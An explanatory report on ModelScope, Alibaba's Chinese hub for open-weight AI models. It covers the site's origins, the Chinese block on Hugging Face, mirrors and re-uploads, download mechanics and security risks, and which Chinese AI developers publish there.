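# ModelScope as a distribution hub for Chinese open-weight models

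## What ModelScope is and why China has its own model hub

ModelScope is a Chinese website that stores AI models and lets anyone download them. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, opened it in November 2022 with a committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional society for computer scientists. Many of China's best-known language-model developers publish there, including Alibaba's competitors, and they usually also put the same model on Hugging Face, a larger American site. Hugging Face has been hard to reach from mainland China since 2023, so sites like ModelScope are the simplest place for programmers there to download a model.

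### Weights, hubs and model cards

A trained AI model is in practice a set of files containing numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone with the files and a program to run them has a working copy. A model has "open weights" if its developer publishes these files for download, though the developer may keep the training data and training code private. Chinese companies and much of the press call such models "open source", though strictly that term requires more than published weights. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, whereas they can use a closed model only by sending requests to the developer's servers.

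Model files are so large that distributing them takes a site built for the purpose, called a model hub. One of the first models on ModelScope had six billion parameters, which take up 12 gigabytes at two bytes each (a common format), and the largest current models take up hundreds of gigabytes. A hub keeps each model in its own folder, called a repository, and tracks successive versions of the files. People can download the files by clicking a button, and programs can fetch them using the model's address, which is an account name followed by a model name, as in "Qwen/Qwen-1_8B-Chat" (Qwen is Alibaba's family of models). Because so much software fetches its models this way, an outage at a hub can break programs whose users have never visited the site.

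Besides the weights, a repository holds configuration files, usually a licence, and a description page called the model card. The card is meant to explain what the model is for, how well it performs and where it fails, but it is voluntary and its quality varies. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of why some Hugging Face models become popular, reports that earlier researchers graded cards from 0 to 5 and found that the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better cards than the 1,000 least-downloaded. This may only mean that well-staffed developers write better cards.

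Hugging Face, a New York company founded in 2016, set the pattern for model hubs. When the American chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive said it had more than 3 million models and 18 million users (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*).

### Who started ModelScope, and when

Alibaba (2022) presented ModelScope as a new platform on 3 November 2022, the opening day of its annual cloud conference in Hangzhou. ModelScope's own staff also give November 2022 as the start date in *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). TechNode's *Alibaba's ModelScope attracts over 2 million developers amid AI frenzy* (2023) instead gives June 2022, citing a Chinese newspaper's report of remarks by an Alibaba vice-president. The June date may refer to an internal milestone, but judging by the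 launch announcement, nobody outside Alibaba could have used the site then.

Sources differ somewhat on who founded ModelScope. Dai and colleagues name the federation's Open Source Development Technology Committee and Alibaba as initiators, and describe the site as open, neutral and non-profit. The Hangzhou government's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026) also lists the federation as an initiator. Alibaba's launch announcement doesn't mention the federation and presents the platform as Alibaba Cloud's. According to the announcement, DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, contributed more than 300 models it had built over the previous five years, and individual developers had added a few dozen more. The federation may therefore have been involved from the start, but at the launch Alibaba supplied most of the models, the servers and the publicity.

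Alibaba called the new site a "model as a service" platform. Such a platform offers trained models ready for use, much as cloud companies rent out storage and computing power, so customers need not train their own. In a launch-week interview with Alizila, Alibaba's news site, Zhou Jingren of DAMO Academy said that small companies and research institutes lacked the computing power, data and algorithms to do AI research. On ModelScope they could try a model online for free, download it, fine-tune it, and run the result on Alibaba Cloud or anywhere else. Alibaba has a commercial interest in offering free models because companies that build on them need computing power, which it sells. Zhou made a similar connection a year later in Alizila's *Q&A*, where he listed models alongside the cloud infrastructure and development tools that Alibaba offers to corporate customers.

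ModelScope opened six months before the first known outage of Hugging Face in China, with a Chinese-only interface and a catalogue made up mostly of Alibaba's own work. Alibaba therefore did not build it in response to the block, but the block later gave Chinese developers a much stronger reason to use it.

### How Hugging Face became hard to reach

Hugging Face was trying to attract Chinese developers when the trouble began. It had opened an account on the messaging service WeChat in November 2022 and started a Chinese-language blog in April 2023. Its post *Introducing HuggingFace blog for Chinese speakers* praised several Chinese projects, including ModelScope's text-to-video models.

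On 8 May 2023, a user of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, reported that Hugging Face would not load. Access soon returned, but it was lost again by 12 September and did not come back. *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, by L-Squared, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the fullest account of these months. The technology writer Kevin Xu noticed the September failure separately and posted about it on the 12th, he recalls in *China may stay permanently behind the US in generative AI*.

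Chiu (2024) reported for the news site Rest of World that the Great Firewall, the Chinese state's internet filter, began blocking huggingface.co on 7 May 2023, a day before the Zhihu complaint and four months before the lasting outage. Chiu had early access to data from GFWeb, a research system that tests millions of web addresses from inside and outside China and recognises the particular way the filter cuts connections. The filter may have blocked the site in May, let traffic through again for a while, and blocked it for good by September, but this is a reconstruction, and nobody has published a continuous record.

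Measurements thus show that the state's filter stopped the traffic, but not who gave the order or why. The best-known attempt to find out was by a Beijing engineer who posted on Zhihu as Johnson7788. From 12 September to 8 October he published near-daily updates, ran network diagnostics, wrote to Hugging Face and telephoned a series of government offices, each of which referred him elsewhere. On 19 September he concluded that the block came from the Chinese side and that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had imposed it. His diagnostics could support the first conclusion, but the second was a reasonable guess. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told Chiu that when sites go down in batches, the regulator's officials usually make the decision.

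A Hugging Face spokesperson was no more specific, telling Matsakis (2023), in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*, that "there's not much we can do against government regulations for now", without naming a regulation.

### The 2023 rules as a possible cause

Most observers had in mind China's rules on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023. According to L-Squared's summary, the rules cover services offered to the general public but not those for business users. The content that covered services generate must comply with existing controls on online speech. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms in the regulator's registry. Another provision encourages domestic basic technology and shared infrastructure for generative AI.

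Hugging Face is an awkward case because it mostly hosts files, and a file of weights generates nothing until somebody runs it. But the site also offers live demos, where any visitor can type a request and get an uncensored answer. L-Squared considers the cause unclear but says one likely reason is that the site gave access to code and demos of models that did not comply. A doctoral student at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued on Zhihu that the site clearly broke the rules and should have been disciplined sooner.

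The timing counts against the simplest version of this theory. If GFWeb's date is right, the first block came three months before the rules took effect, so they cannot have been its legal basis, although they may explain why the September block lasted. Hugging Face also serves its demos from a separate address, hf.space, which kept working long after the main one had failed, according to an undated thread on the company's own forum, *Hf.space has been blocked in China*. A censor worried chiefly about demos would surely have blocked hf.space first. However, the evidence for this sequence is only users' reports, and the Great Firewall is often inconsistent.

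A broader explanation fits the May date better. The authorities had blocked ChatGPT's address on 2 March 2023 and dozens of imitators the same month, and Chiu found that most of the other AI sites on the list were tools for editing images and video. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told her that the Party is sensitive to any content-generating platform outside its control. On that view, Hugging Face was one large foreign AI site among many. L-Squared suggests a secondary motive, to push developers towards Chinese platforms. That would be consistent with the article on home-grown technology, but no official is on record as saying so.

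### Access in 2026

There is little sign that the block has lifted, but recent measurements are scarce. The tracker behind Voidly's *Is Hugging Face blocked in China?* had suspended its live checks on 30 November 2026 and showed no verdict. The developers of pyVideoTrans, a video-translation program, tell users that people in mainland China cannot reach Hugging Face directly, and have set the program to download from a substitute site by default. The forum thread about hf.space suggests, if its users are right, that the block is tighter than it was in 2023.

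Some people still get past the filter with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic. Universities and companies often have legal access to one, but individual programmers and beginners mostly do not. L-Squared mentions a programmer who had three years' salary confiscated after using one. VPNs may also be getting harder to use. The *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the group Human Rights in China (HRIC), describes leaked documents on the Great Firewall's improved ability to identify particular VPNs.

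Since August 2026 Chinese developers have also had to worry about who owns Hugging Face. Nvidia is buying the company for $12.93 billion, about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*. Huang has promised that the site will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips. In late August, before that promise, OSChina, the company behind the Chinese code-hosting site Gitee, told TMTPost in *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？* that complete reliance on one overseas platform is a supply-chain risk and that China urgently needs independent AI communities. OSChina has a commercial interest in this view, since it runs such a community and is preparing to go public. But the worry has some basis, because an American parent company is subject to American law.

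### Mirror, re-upload or official repository

A user in China who cannot open the American site Hugging Face has three ways to get a model without a VPN. They differ in who uploaded the files and in what happens if Hugging Face is no longer available, though people often call all three "mirrors".

A mirror, strictly speaking, automatically copies or relays another hub. The best known is HF-Mirror (hf-mirror.com), a self-described public-interest project that stands in for the whole huggingface.co address. Users only need to change the address from which Hugging Face's own download tool fetches files, and everything else works as before. Some mirrors keep no full copy. Olah, a free program for running such a mirror, stores pieces of a file only when a user first requests them and serves later requests from that store.

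A mirror still depends on the original site. Some developers release a model only to people who have applied for permission. HF-Mirror has no log-in of its own, so its users must apply on Hugging Face and bring back an access code. For people behind the filter, that means reaching the site they were trying to avoid. Capacity is also a problem, and the makers of pyVideoTrans complain of broken downloads, timeouts and a limit on requests at hf-mirror.com.

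A re-upload is a copy of a model that a third party has posted by hand under its own account. It is stored on the domestic hub's servers, so it stays available if Hugging Face does not. But the user has to trust that the uploader copied the right files, left them unaltered and will replace them when the developer issues a correction.

An official repository is one the developer maintains itself. When DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen team posts weights from its own ModelScope account, those files are originals as much as the ones on Hugging Face, and the developer can update both.

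ModelScope contains both official repositories and re-uploads, but as a whole it is not a mirror of Hugging Face. It began with Alibaba's own models and has never held more than a fraction of Hugging Face's catalogue. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) screened 15 model hubs and kept five for analysis, including ModelScope and Hugging Face as separate platforms.

The mislabelling comes largely from software guides. A tutorial on Tencent Cloud's developer site lists modelscope.cn among Hugging Face "mirror sources", next to hf-mirror.com. *Use mirror to download models and datasets*, a guide for the language-processing library MindNLP, likewise lists ModelScope as an option for a setting called "mirror", though it warns that no single source has every model. The loose usage does no harm to a programmer who only wants the file, but it misleads anyone trying to work out where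 Chinese models come from, because it presents a site where models are first published as a copy of another site.

The quickest way to check whether a model's developer uploaded it to ModelScope is to look at the account name. *支持的模型和数据集* ("Supported models and datasets"), a page in the documentation for the fine-tuning toolkit ms-swift, has a table that pairs each model's ModelScope address with its Hugging Face address. Alibaba's Qwen-1_8B-Chat is under the account "Qwen" on both sites, which suggests that both repositories are official. A different account name on ModelScope suggests a re-upload. This check matters most for foreign models. TechNode reported in August 2023 that ModelScope carried Llama 2, from the American company Meta, but a model's presence on the site is not evidence that its developer uploaded it.

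### The other Chinese hubs

ModelScope has domestic competitors. The search company Baidu's AI Studio hosts models and projects, but in 2023 contributors had to use Baidu's own programming framework, so the many who used a different one had to convert their work. Gitee AI grew out of Gitee, OSChina's code-hosting site, and OSChina now promotes the AI platform as 模力方舟 (Moli Fangzhou). WiseModel, from the company 始智AI, is one of the download sources built into MindNLP. GitCode, the code-hosting site of the Chinese programmers' network CSDN, also hosts AI models.

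In October 2023, none of the Chinese hubs looked like a replacement for Hugging Face. L-Squared searched for "Llama" and got about 200 results on Gitee, against more than 9,000 on Hugging Face. It also noted that Chinese companies seemed reluctant to publish on hubs run by their competitors. OSChina, which runs Gitee, had that problem because Baidu owned 51.54% of it until a funding round that year, when OSChina bought back control and cut Baidu's share to 14.04%.

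## How a model is published on ModelScope and downloaded

A developer that wants its model on both ModelScope and Hugging Face has to upload it twice, because changes to an official repository on one hub do not carry over to the other. The upload steps are much the same on both.

### Publishing a model

The developer first registers a personal or organisation account and obtains an access token, a long password that lets a program act for the account. *Push Model*, from the documentation of the fine-tuning toolkit ms-swift, lists both as requirements.

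Next the developer creates a repository, which takes one command in modelscope-hub, ModelScope's official upload and download program, according to its documentation. The developer names the model and can add a licence, a description and a Chinese display name. The developer also makes the repository public, private or "internal", an intermediate setting. A private repository lets the developer upload and test the files before a launch.

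A second command uploads a file or a whole folder, which normally contains the weights, the configuration files and a text file called the model card. Each upload creates a new version with a short note on what changed. Uploads go to a main line of versions called "master" unless the developer chooses another. The developer can mark a version for users with a tag such as "v1.0".

Size is the main practical difficulty. By default, the program accepts files of up to 100 GB and up to 100,000 files at a time, according to ModelScope (2026), so developers have to split the weights of the largest models across many files. If the connection drops, the developer reruns the command and the program skips what it has already sent. People who fine-tune models with ms-swift can avoid a separate upload by adding three settings to the training command, and the toolkit then sends the results to ModelScope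 during training.

Two quirks of an older upload function, which SWIFT documents, still matter when comparing copies of a model. The function required a file named configuration.json, which Hugging Face does not require, so a model's repositories on the two sites could differ by at least that file. It also labelled a model with the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use, unless the uploader named another. Someone who re-uploaded another developer's model without naming a licence could therefore advertise more generous terms than the developer had granted.

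In June 2026, ModelScope was restricting programmatic deletion of repositories for security reasons and telling developers to use the website instead. It plans to lift the restriction once it can issue tokens with limited permissions, presumably because anyone who stole a current token could delete all of a developer's repositories. Deleting a repository stops new downloads from it but doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded or re-uploaded elsewhere.

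### Downloading a model

Most models on the site are public, and anyone can download them directly (ModelScope, 2026). Private models require a token. Programs can also search the catalogue through a public API, which ModelScope describes in a machine-readable file. They can filter models by owner, task or licence and sort them by downloads, likes or last update. Each query can reach at most 3,000 results, so a researcher surveying the whole site would have to split the search into smaller queries.

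The download itself has two stages. The program requests a list of the files in the repository at a given version, and then fetches each file on the list from its own address. Pavan Madduri, an engineer writing for the CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source infrastructure software, sets out the address patterns of both hubs:

| Stage | ModelScope | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| List the files | `modelscope.cn/api/v1/models/MODEL/repo/files?Revision=VERSION&Recursive=true` | `huggingface.co/api/models/MODEL?revision=VERSION` |
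| Fetch one file | `modelscope.cn/models/MODEL/resolve/VERSION/FILE` | `huggingface.co/MODEL/resolve/VERSION/FILE` |

MODEL stands for the account and model name, such as "deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1". The patterns for fetching a file differ only in the site's name and the extra word "models". The lists differ more, since only ModelScope wraps its list in an outer layer of status information. Hugging Face may also redirect a request for a large file to separate storage, whereas ModelScope serves the file directly. A program written for one hub therefore needs only minor changes to work with the other.

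VERSION can be a branch (a line of versions, such as "master"), a tag or a commit hash (a string that identifies one state of the repository). If the user doesn't specify one, modelscope-hub takes the latest state of "master", which changes whenever the developer uploads something, so two people who run the same command a month apart may get different models. Users who need repeatable results should give a commit hash, since a developer can move a tag.

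The program checks files for transmission errors as they arrive and keeps them in a local folder, so later runs don't have to download them again. It can resume an interrupted transfer partway through a file. On Alibaba Cloud machines, it uses a faster internal route by default, which gives a small advantage to customers who rent computing from ModelScope's owner.

### Switching between hubs

Many developers use the same account and model name on ModelScope and Hugging Face, so software can use the same identifier for a model on either hub. In Twinkle's *Hub*, part of the documentation for a training toolkit, the address "ms://Qwen/Qwen3.5-4B" fetches a model from ModelScope; changing "ms" to "hf" fetches it from Hugging Face.

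More often the switch is an environment variable, a named value that a program reads from the operating system when it starts. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, loads models from ModelScope instead of Hugging Face if VLLM_USE_MODELSCOPE is set to true, according to Red Hat's *Environment variables*. The rest of the command can stay the same. vLLM's *Quickstart* for Huawei's Ascend chips recommends the setting to speed up downloads, and loosely calls ModelScope a mirror. SGLang, a similar program, has its own version, SGLANG_USE_MODELSCOPE, according to SGLang's *Use Models From ModelScope*.

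Xinference, another program for running open models, chooses the download source automatically. It normally uses Hugging Face but switches to ModelScope if the computer's language is Simplified Chinese, according to Xinference's *Download Sources*. Language is only a rough guide to location. If a programmer in Shanghai has a computer set to English, Xinference will try Hugging Face, which probably won't load, and the programmer must change the source by hand.

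These switches work only if the chosen hub has the model. Xinference tells users to check each model's page for whether ModelScope is one of its sources. Names can also differ slightly between hubs. A guide to the Qwen models, hosted on Mintlify, warns that the account is "qwen" on ModelScope and "Qwen" on Hugging Face, although other guides now use the capital on both.

### How long a large model takes

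DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, an open-weight model from DeepSeek, is an extreme case, with 1.6 trillion parameters that take up about 1.6 terabytes at roughly one byte each. Downloading them takes about 3.6 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second running at full speed throughout, or about 36 hours at 100 megabits per second. Uploading takes the developer just as long at the same speeds, and must be done once for each hub.

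Companies that run such models often need a copy on many machines. If 200 machines each fetch this one separately, they download 320 terabytes from the hub, which would take about 30 days over a shared 1-gigabit-per-second connection.

Dragonfly, a free program that originated at Alibaba, avoids most of this traffic by having the machines pass the files to each other. One machine, the seed, downloads the model from the hub and cuts each file into pieces. A scheduler determines which machines exchange which pieces. The seed can pass on each piece as soon as it arrives, and every machine that has received a piece can supply it to others. The hub then sends about 1.6 terabytes instead of 320. Each of the 200 machines still receives a full copy, but nearly all the traffic stays on the company's internal network. If that network is fast enough, the last machine finishes soon after the seed, so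 the job takes a little over 3.6 hours.

Dragonfly can now download models directly from both hubs, according to Madduri's article for the CNCF. A user can give it a model's name, a version and, for a private model, an access token. Previously, the user had to work out the address of every file first, and this lost track of the version and the token.

### Using a model without downloading it

Most people lack hardware that can run a model of this size. For them, ModelScope offers API-Inference, which runs some of the hosted models on ModelScope's servers. The user's program sends an access token, the model's name and a message, and gets text back. The service uses OpenAI's format, so software written for OpenAI's models needs only a new address, token and model name. Alibaba Cloud's *又又又上新啦!魔搭免费模型推理API支持DeepSeek-R1,Qwen2.5-VL,Flux.1 dev及Lora等*, an undated announcement of new models on the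 service, includes examples in which DeepSeek-R1 returns its reasoning separately from its final answer, a vision model accepts the address of a picture along with a question about it, and an image generator returns a link to the finished picture.

The announcement put the number of available models at nearly 3,000. ModelScope chooses them mainly by popularity, measured by likes, downloads and similar figures, according to Cherry Studio's *ModelScope*, a guide for users of a desktop chat program. A new model with few likes or downloads is therefore unlikely to be among them.

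According to Cherry Studio's guide, each user gets 2,000 free requests per day, and the count resets at midnight Chinese time. Once a user reaches the limit, the server returns an error until the next day. fremodel's *How to Get a Free ModelScope API Key (2026)* (2026) gives the same total but adds a cap of 500 requests a day for any one model. fremodel is a third-party site, and ModelScope can change its limits at any time, so the 500-request cap is safer to plan around.

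Guides also differ on who can sign up. UNIChat's *ModelScope*, written for users of another chat program, says users need a mainland Chinese phone number and an identity card number, whereas fremodel mentions only an Alibaba account or a phone number. If UNIChat's guide is right, most people outside China can't sign up, although they can still download public weights.

Using an open-weight model through API-Inference gives much weaker access than having the weights, and in practice resembles using a closed model. Someone with the files can examine the model's parameters and keep the same version for years, whereas an API-Inference user loses access if ModelScope drops the model. The user also can't tell exactly what is running. The requests in Alibaba Cloud's examples include a model's name but no version, and there are no files to check.

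### What can go wrong with a copy

Because the two official repositories are separate, their contents can differ. A developer might correct a configuration file on Hugging Face but update ModelScope a week later or not at all. Even small files matter, since an error in the settings that format a conversation can make a good model perform badly. Two researchers, one testing the ModelScope copy and the other the Hugging Face copy, may then get different scores from what they believe is the same model.

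A re-upload can be hard to spot because its account name may closely resemble the developer's, and the model card, licence and benchmark results are easy to copy. Following a link from the developer's own website is safer than picking the first search result.

The most serious danger comes from the Python files that some repositories include. The model needs these files in order to load, usually because its design is too new for standard software. ModelScope's own guide to vLLM starts a Qwen model with a single command that selects ModelScope, fixes the version at v1.1.8 and adds the option "trust-remote-code". That option lets code from the repository run on the user's machine, where it can generally do whatever the user can, so it could read private files and steal passwords. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* examined this practice. Fixing the version helps, because code added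 later won't reach the user. But someone who reads the code on Hugging Face and then switches to ModelScope, which takes one setting, will run ModelScope's copy, which may be different.

Weight files in the older ".bin" format can also contain malicious code that runs when a program opens them, while the newer "safetensors" format holds only numbers and descriptive data. ModelScope's documentation shows how to download the safetensors files and skip the others, but this does not protect against separate Python files in the same repository.

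Users can check whether a file from ModelScope matches the one in the developer's Hugging Face repository by comparing their hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the hashes match, the files are for all practical purposes identical.

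The official program's check is more limited because it compares a download with the hash that ModelScope supplies. A match shows that the file arrived intact, but a file that was altered before it was uploaded will also match. To detect a bad re-upload, the user needs hashes from the developer and needs to compare every file in the repository, because identical weights can come with different code. Even a complete match proves only that the copies are the same, so a model with a hidden flaw has that flaw on both hubs.

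A hash mismatch does not prove tampering, because the developer may have split the same weights into files of a different size or saved them in another format. Either would change the hashes without changing the model. Users in mainland China also have trouble getting the hashes they most need for comparison, which are on Hugging Face. They can use HF-Mirror, but then they have to trust it to relay the hashes correctly.

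## Which developers publish on ModelScope, and why they use a competitor's site

DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Baichuan, 01.AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, MiniMax and Moonshot all have accounts on ModelScope, though they have built models that compete with Alibaba's Qwen. There is solid evidence that DeepSeek and Z.ai still publish official copies of their models on both ModelScope and Hugging Face. The evidence is fairly good for Moonshot and thin for the other four.

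Alibaba's competitors probably publish on ModelScope because programmers in mainland China have trouble opening Hugging Face and a second upload takes little work. Keeping a model off ModelScope also wouldn't keep it from Alibaba, which can download it from Hugging Face.

### The seven developers' accounts

The ms-swift toolkit's list of supported models is the handiest guide to who uses which account.

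| Developer | ModelScope account | Hugging Face account | Early model on ModelScope | Newest model confirmed there | Licence of that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | deepseek-ai | deepseek-ai | DeepSeek LLM (2023) | DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | MIT |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | ZhipuAI | zai-org | ChatGLM2-6B (2023) | GLM-5.2 (2026) | MIT |
| Baichuan | baichuan-inc | baichuan-inc | Baichuan-7B (2023) | Unknown | Unknown |
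| 01.AI | 01ai | 01-ai | Yi-6B (2023) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai_AI_Laboratory | internlm | InternLM-7B (2023) | Unknown | Unknown |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | MiniMaxAI | MiniMax-Text-01 (2025) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Moonshot | moonshotai | moonshotai | Moonlight (2025) | Kimi K2 (2025); Kimi K3 (2026) is likely | Kimi K3 License, for K3 |

Each year given is when the model was released, and its developer may have uploaded something earlier. It is unknown whether both hubs received any of the newest models on the same day.

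Four of the seven use different names on the two sites, so a mismatch is only a weak sign of a re-upload. A clearer sign is an account name that has nothing to do with the developer. In July 2025, for example, a ModelScope community round-up recommended Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, a small Microsoft model hosted under an account called "LLM-Research".

### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, Flash with 284 billion parameters and Pro with 1.6 trillion. Each size has a base model, which has only been through the first and longest stage of training, and a finished model, which DeepSeek trained further to reason and follow instructions. DeepSeek's model card links to all four models on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, so users in China can get the full range.

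The four together take up roughly 3 terabytes, because most parameters in the finished models take up half a byte rather than a whole one. Uploading them to a second hub at 1 gigabit per second takes between six and seven hours, which is little trouble for a company that can train such a model.

The card also shows why a usable copy needs more than the weights. Chat models usually come with a template, a short file that specifies how software should format a conversation as text for the model. Instead of a template in the usual format, DeepSeek supplies V4 with a folder of Python scripts and test cases. If someone re-uploaded the weights without the folder, users would have to guess the format. An official second copy lowers that risk, provided DeepSeek keeps both copies up to date.

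V4 is released under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive. Anyone, including Alibaba, may run the model, change it or sell access to it.

### Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax in 2026

Moonshot's record is harder to establish because news reports tend to mention only Hugging Face. Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on its own services on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by the 27th. 许 (2026) reports in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* that they went up on Hugging Face on the evening of the 27th. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, also names only Hugging Face.

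The model card for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has a ModelScope link at the top. A copy of the card on GitCode, another Chinese hub, already had the link on 31 July, four days after the release. The evidence is weaker than for DeepSeek, because the link is in a row with Moonshot's Twitter and Discord links and may lead to the company's ModelScope account rather than to K3. Moonshot did publish the previous generation, Kimi K2, on ModelScope. The July 2025 round-up links to two versions of it under the account "moonshotai".

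A ModelScope copy of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest model, is plausible but unconfirmed. Moonshot AI promised the weights by 4 November 2026 in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that they appeared on Hugging Face on 5 November, Chinese time. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) also mentions only Hugging Face. Press coverage of K3 left out ModelScope too, so the omission is weak evidence that ModelScope has no copy.

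Z.ai is a clearer case. Its code repository for the GLM-5 series, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists three generations of the model in two number formats each, with links to both hubs for all six downloads. When SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, described the newer GLM-5.3, Z.ai was selling access to it but had not released the weights, which it promised within two weeks. Whether the weights have since reached either hub is unknown.

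MiniMax released the weights of H3, a model that generates video with sound, on 3 August 2026. Zhang (2026) reports in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* that sixteen chipmakers and developer communities announced support for H3 the same day, but doesn't say where MiniMax put the files, so it's unclear whether MiniMax was publishing on ModelScope in 2026.

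Moonshot offered K3 on its own services for 11 days before it published the weights, and K3.1 Pro for about 12. Z.ai planned a similar gap for GLM-5.3, and Alibaba launched its own flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, on 3 August with the weights to follow a week later. During the gap, customers have to buy access from the developer or a company it has approved. Once the weights are out, any company the licence allows can run the model and undercut that price. A developer worried about competition from Alibaba's cloud business therefore gets some protection from the delay and the licence, but almost none from staying off ModelScope.

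### Baichuan, 01.AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Baichuan and 01.AI were early publishers on ModelScope that have since changed strategy. In June 2024, Alizila's *Alibaba Cloud Launches English-language Version of Open-Source AI Model Hub ModelScope* (2024) named Baichuan, along with Zhipu, as one of the leading startups on the site. Baichuan later concentrated on medicine, and in August 2025 it released the weights of Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters. 01.AI released its Yi-1.5 models in May 2024 and a set of coding models that September. In early 2025 its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said it would stop training the largest models and concentrate on products for businesses. It is unknown whether either company put anything new on ModelScope in 2026.

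Shanghai AI Laboratory, which makes the InternLM models, is a state-backed research institute. It has no cloud business to protect, so it has less to lose by publishing on a cloud company's site than Baidu or Tencent might. It wants others to build on its work, as Kunlun did by basing Skywork-R1V3-38B, one of the models recommended in the July 2025 round-up, on the laboratory's InternVL. The laboratory has also run its own hub, OpenXLab, and its model pages for InternLM2 listed ModelScope and OpenXLab alongside Hugging Face.

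### What changed after 2023

Some of Alibaba's rivals were already publishing on ModelScope in October 2023, when L-Squared remarked that Chinese companies were reluctant to publish on competitors' hubs. The remark was an impression, not based on a count. Such reluctance was still reasonable to expect, because a developer that posts its model on Alibaba's site brings Alibaba visitors and may lose some of them to Qwen.

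By the middle of 2025, even the largest rivals had models on ModelScope. A round-up from around the start of July opens with ERNIE 4.5, a family of ten models from Baidu, and also recommends Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, under the account "Tencent-Hunyuan". Baidu runs a competing hub, which in 2023 was tied to its own programming framework. But the sample code for ERNIE on ModelScope uses a version for PyTorch, the framework most developers prefer. The round-up doesn't show which account holds the ERNIE files, so it is unclear whether Baidu uploaded them.

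### Why competitors publish there

The low cost of uploading, which people usually cite first, means that a developer needs very little reason to add a second hub. It can't explain why behaviour changed, though, because uploading was also cheap in 2023, when models were far smaller.

The block on Hugging Face is that reason, and its timing fits. The lasting outage began in September 2023, only a month before L-Squared's remark, so developers might still have hoped then that it would pass. As it continued, a company that published only on Hugging Face made its model awkward for programmers in its home market to get. This explains why developers want a hub inside China, but not why they chose Alibaba's. Some also use other hubs, as the K3 page on GitCode suggests. ModelScope's advantage may be that software such as vLLM and SGLang can already download from it.

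Alibaba has invested in five of the seven, which might seem to explain why they publish on ModelScope. According to press reports at the time, it joined funding rounds for Zhipu and Baichuan in October 2023 and for 01.AI the following month, then led rounds for Moonshot in February 2024 and MiniMax in March 2024. The largest stake with a published size was in Moonshot. Alibaba's annual report put it at about 36%, for roughly $800 million. Later funding rounds will have changed these holdings.

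Alibaba's stakes in these developers don't match the pattern of publishing very well, though. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and was not among the companies Alibaba backed in those years, yet it has the most complete record on ModelScope of the seven. Tencent, one of Alibaba's main rivals, also publishes there. Moonshot released Kimi K2 well over a year after Alibaba invested. Alibaba may have encouraged the startups it backed to use its site, but that wouldn't explain why DeepSeek and Tencent publish there.

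ModelScope's staff describe the site as open, neutral and non-profit, and the China Computer Federation's involvement gives that description some support. This apparent neutrality may make publishing there easier to justify inside a rival company. But Alibaba's own publicity outlet, Alizila, treats ModelScope as an Alibaba Cloud product in its article on the English-language site, and presents the launch as part of the company's effort to bring generative AI to more businesses. A site that is non-profit only in the sense that it charges nothing for downloads can still bring its owner customers.

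A developer's decision to publish open weights may help competitors more than its choice of site. Once DeepSeek has published V4 on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, Alibaba can download it, study it and sell access to it, even if DeepSeek has never opened a ModelScope account. Adding a copy on ModelScope after that mostly helps users in China.

### Alibaba's other interests

Alibaba sells access to its rivals' models, so it has a reason to promote what other developers put on ModelScope. It also makes a competing model, which gives it a reason to neglect their work.

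Alibaba runs ModelScope and makes Qwen, which gives it a reason to steer visitors towards its own models. Its Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and came out a week after the weights for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, so the two models compete for much the same users.

Alibaba earns money when its cloud customers use DeepSeek. Alibaba Cloud runs the larger V4 model on its own servers as *deepseek-v4-pro*, in regions including Beijing, Singapore, Frankfurt, Virginia and Tokyo. The list price in Beijing is 12 yuan per million tokens (word fragments) of input and 24 yuan per million of output. Zhang gives Qwen3.8's launch prices in China as 12 and 36 yuan, so Alibaba was listing a rival's model at a lower output price than its own. The MIT licence doesn't require Alibaba to pay DeepSeek for this, though the two may have a private agreement.

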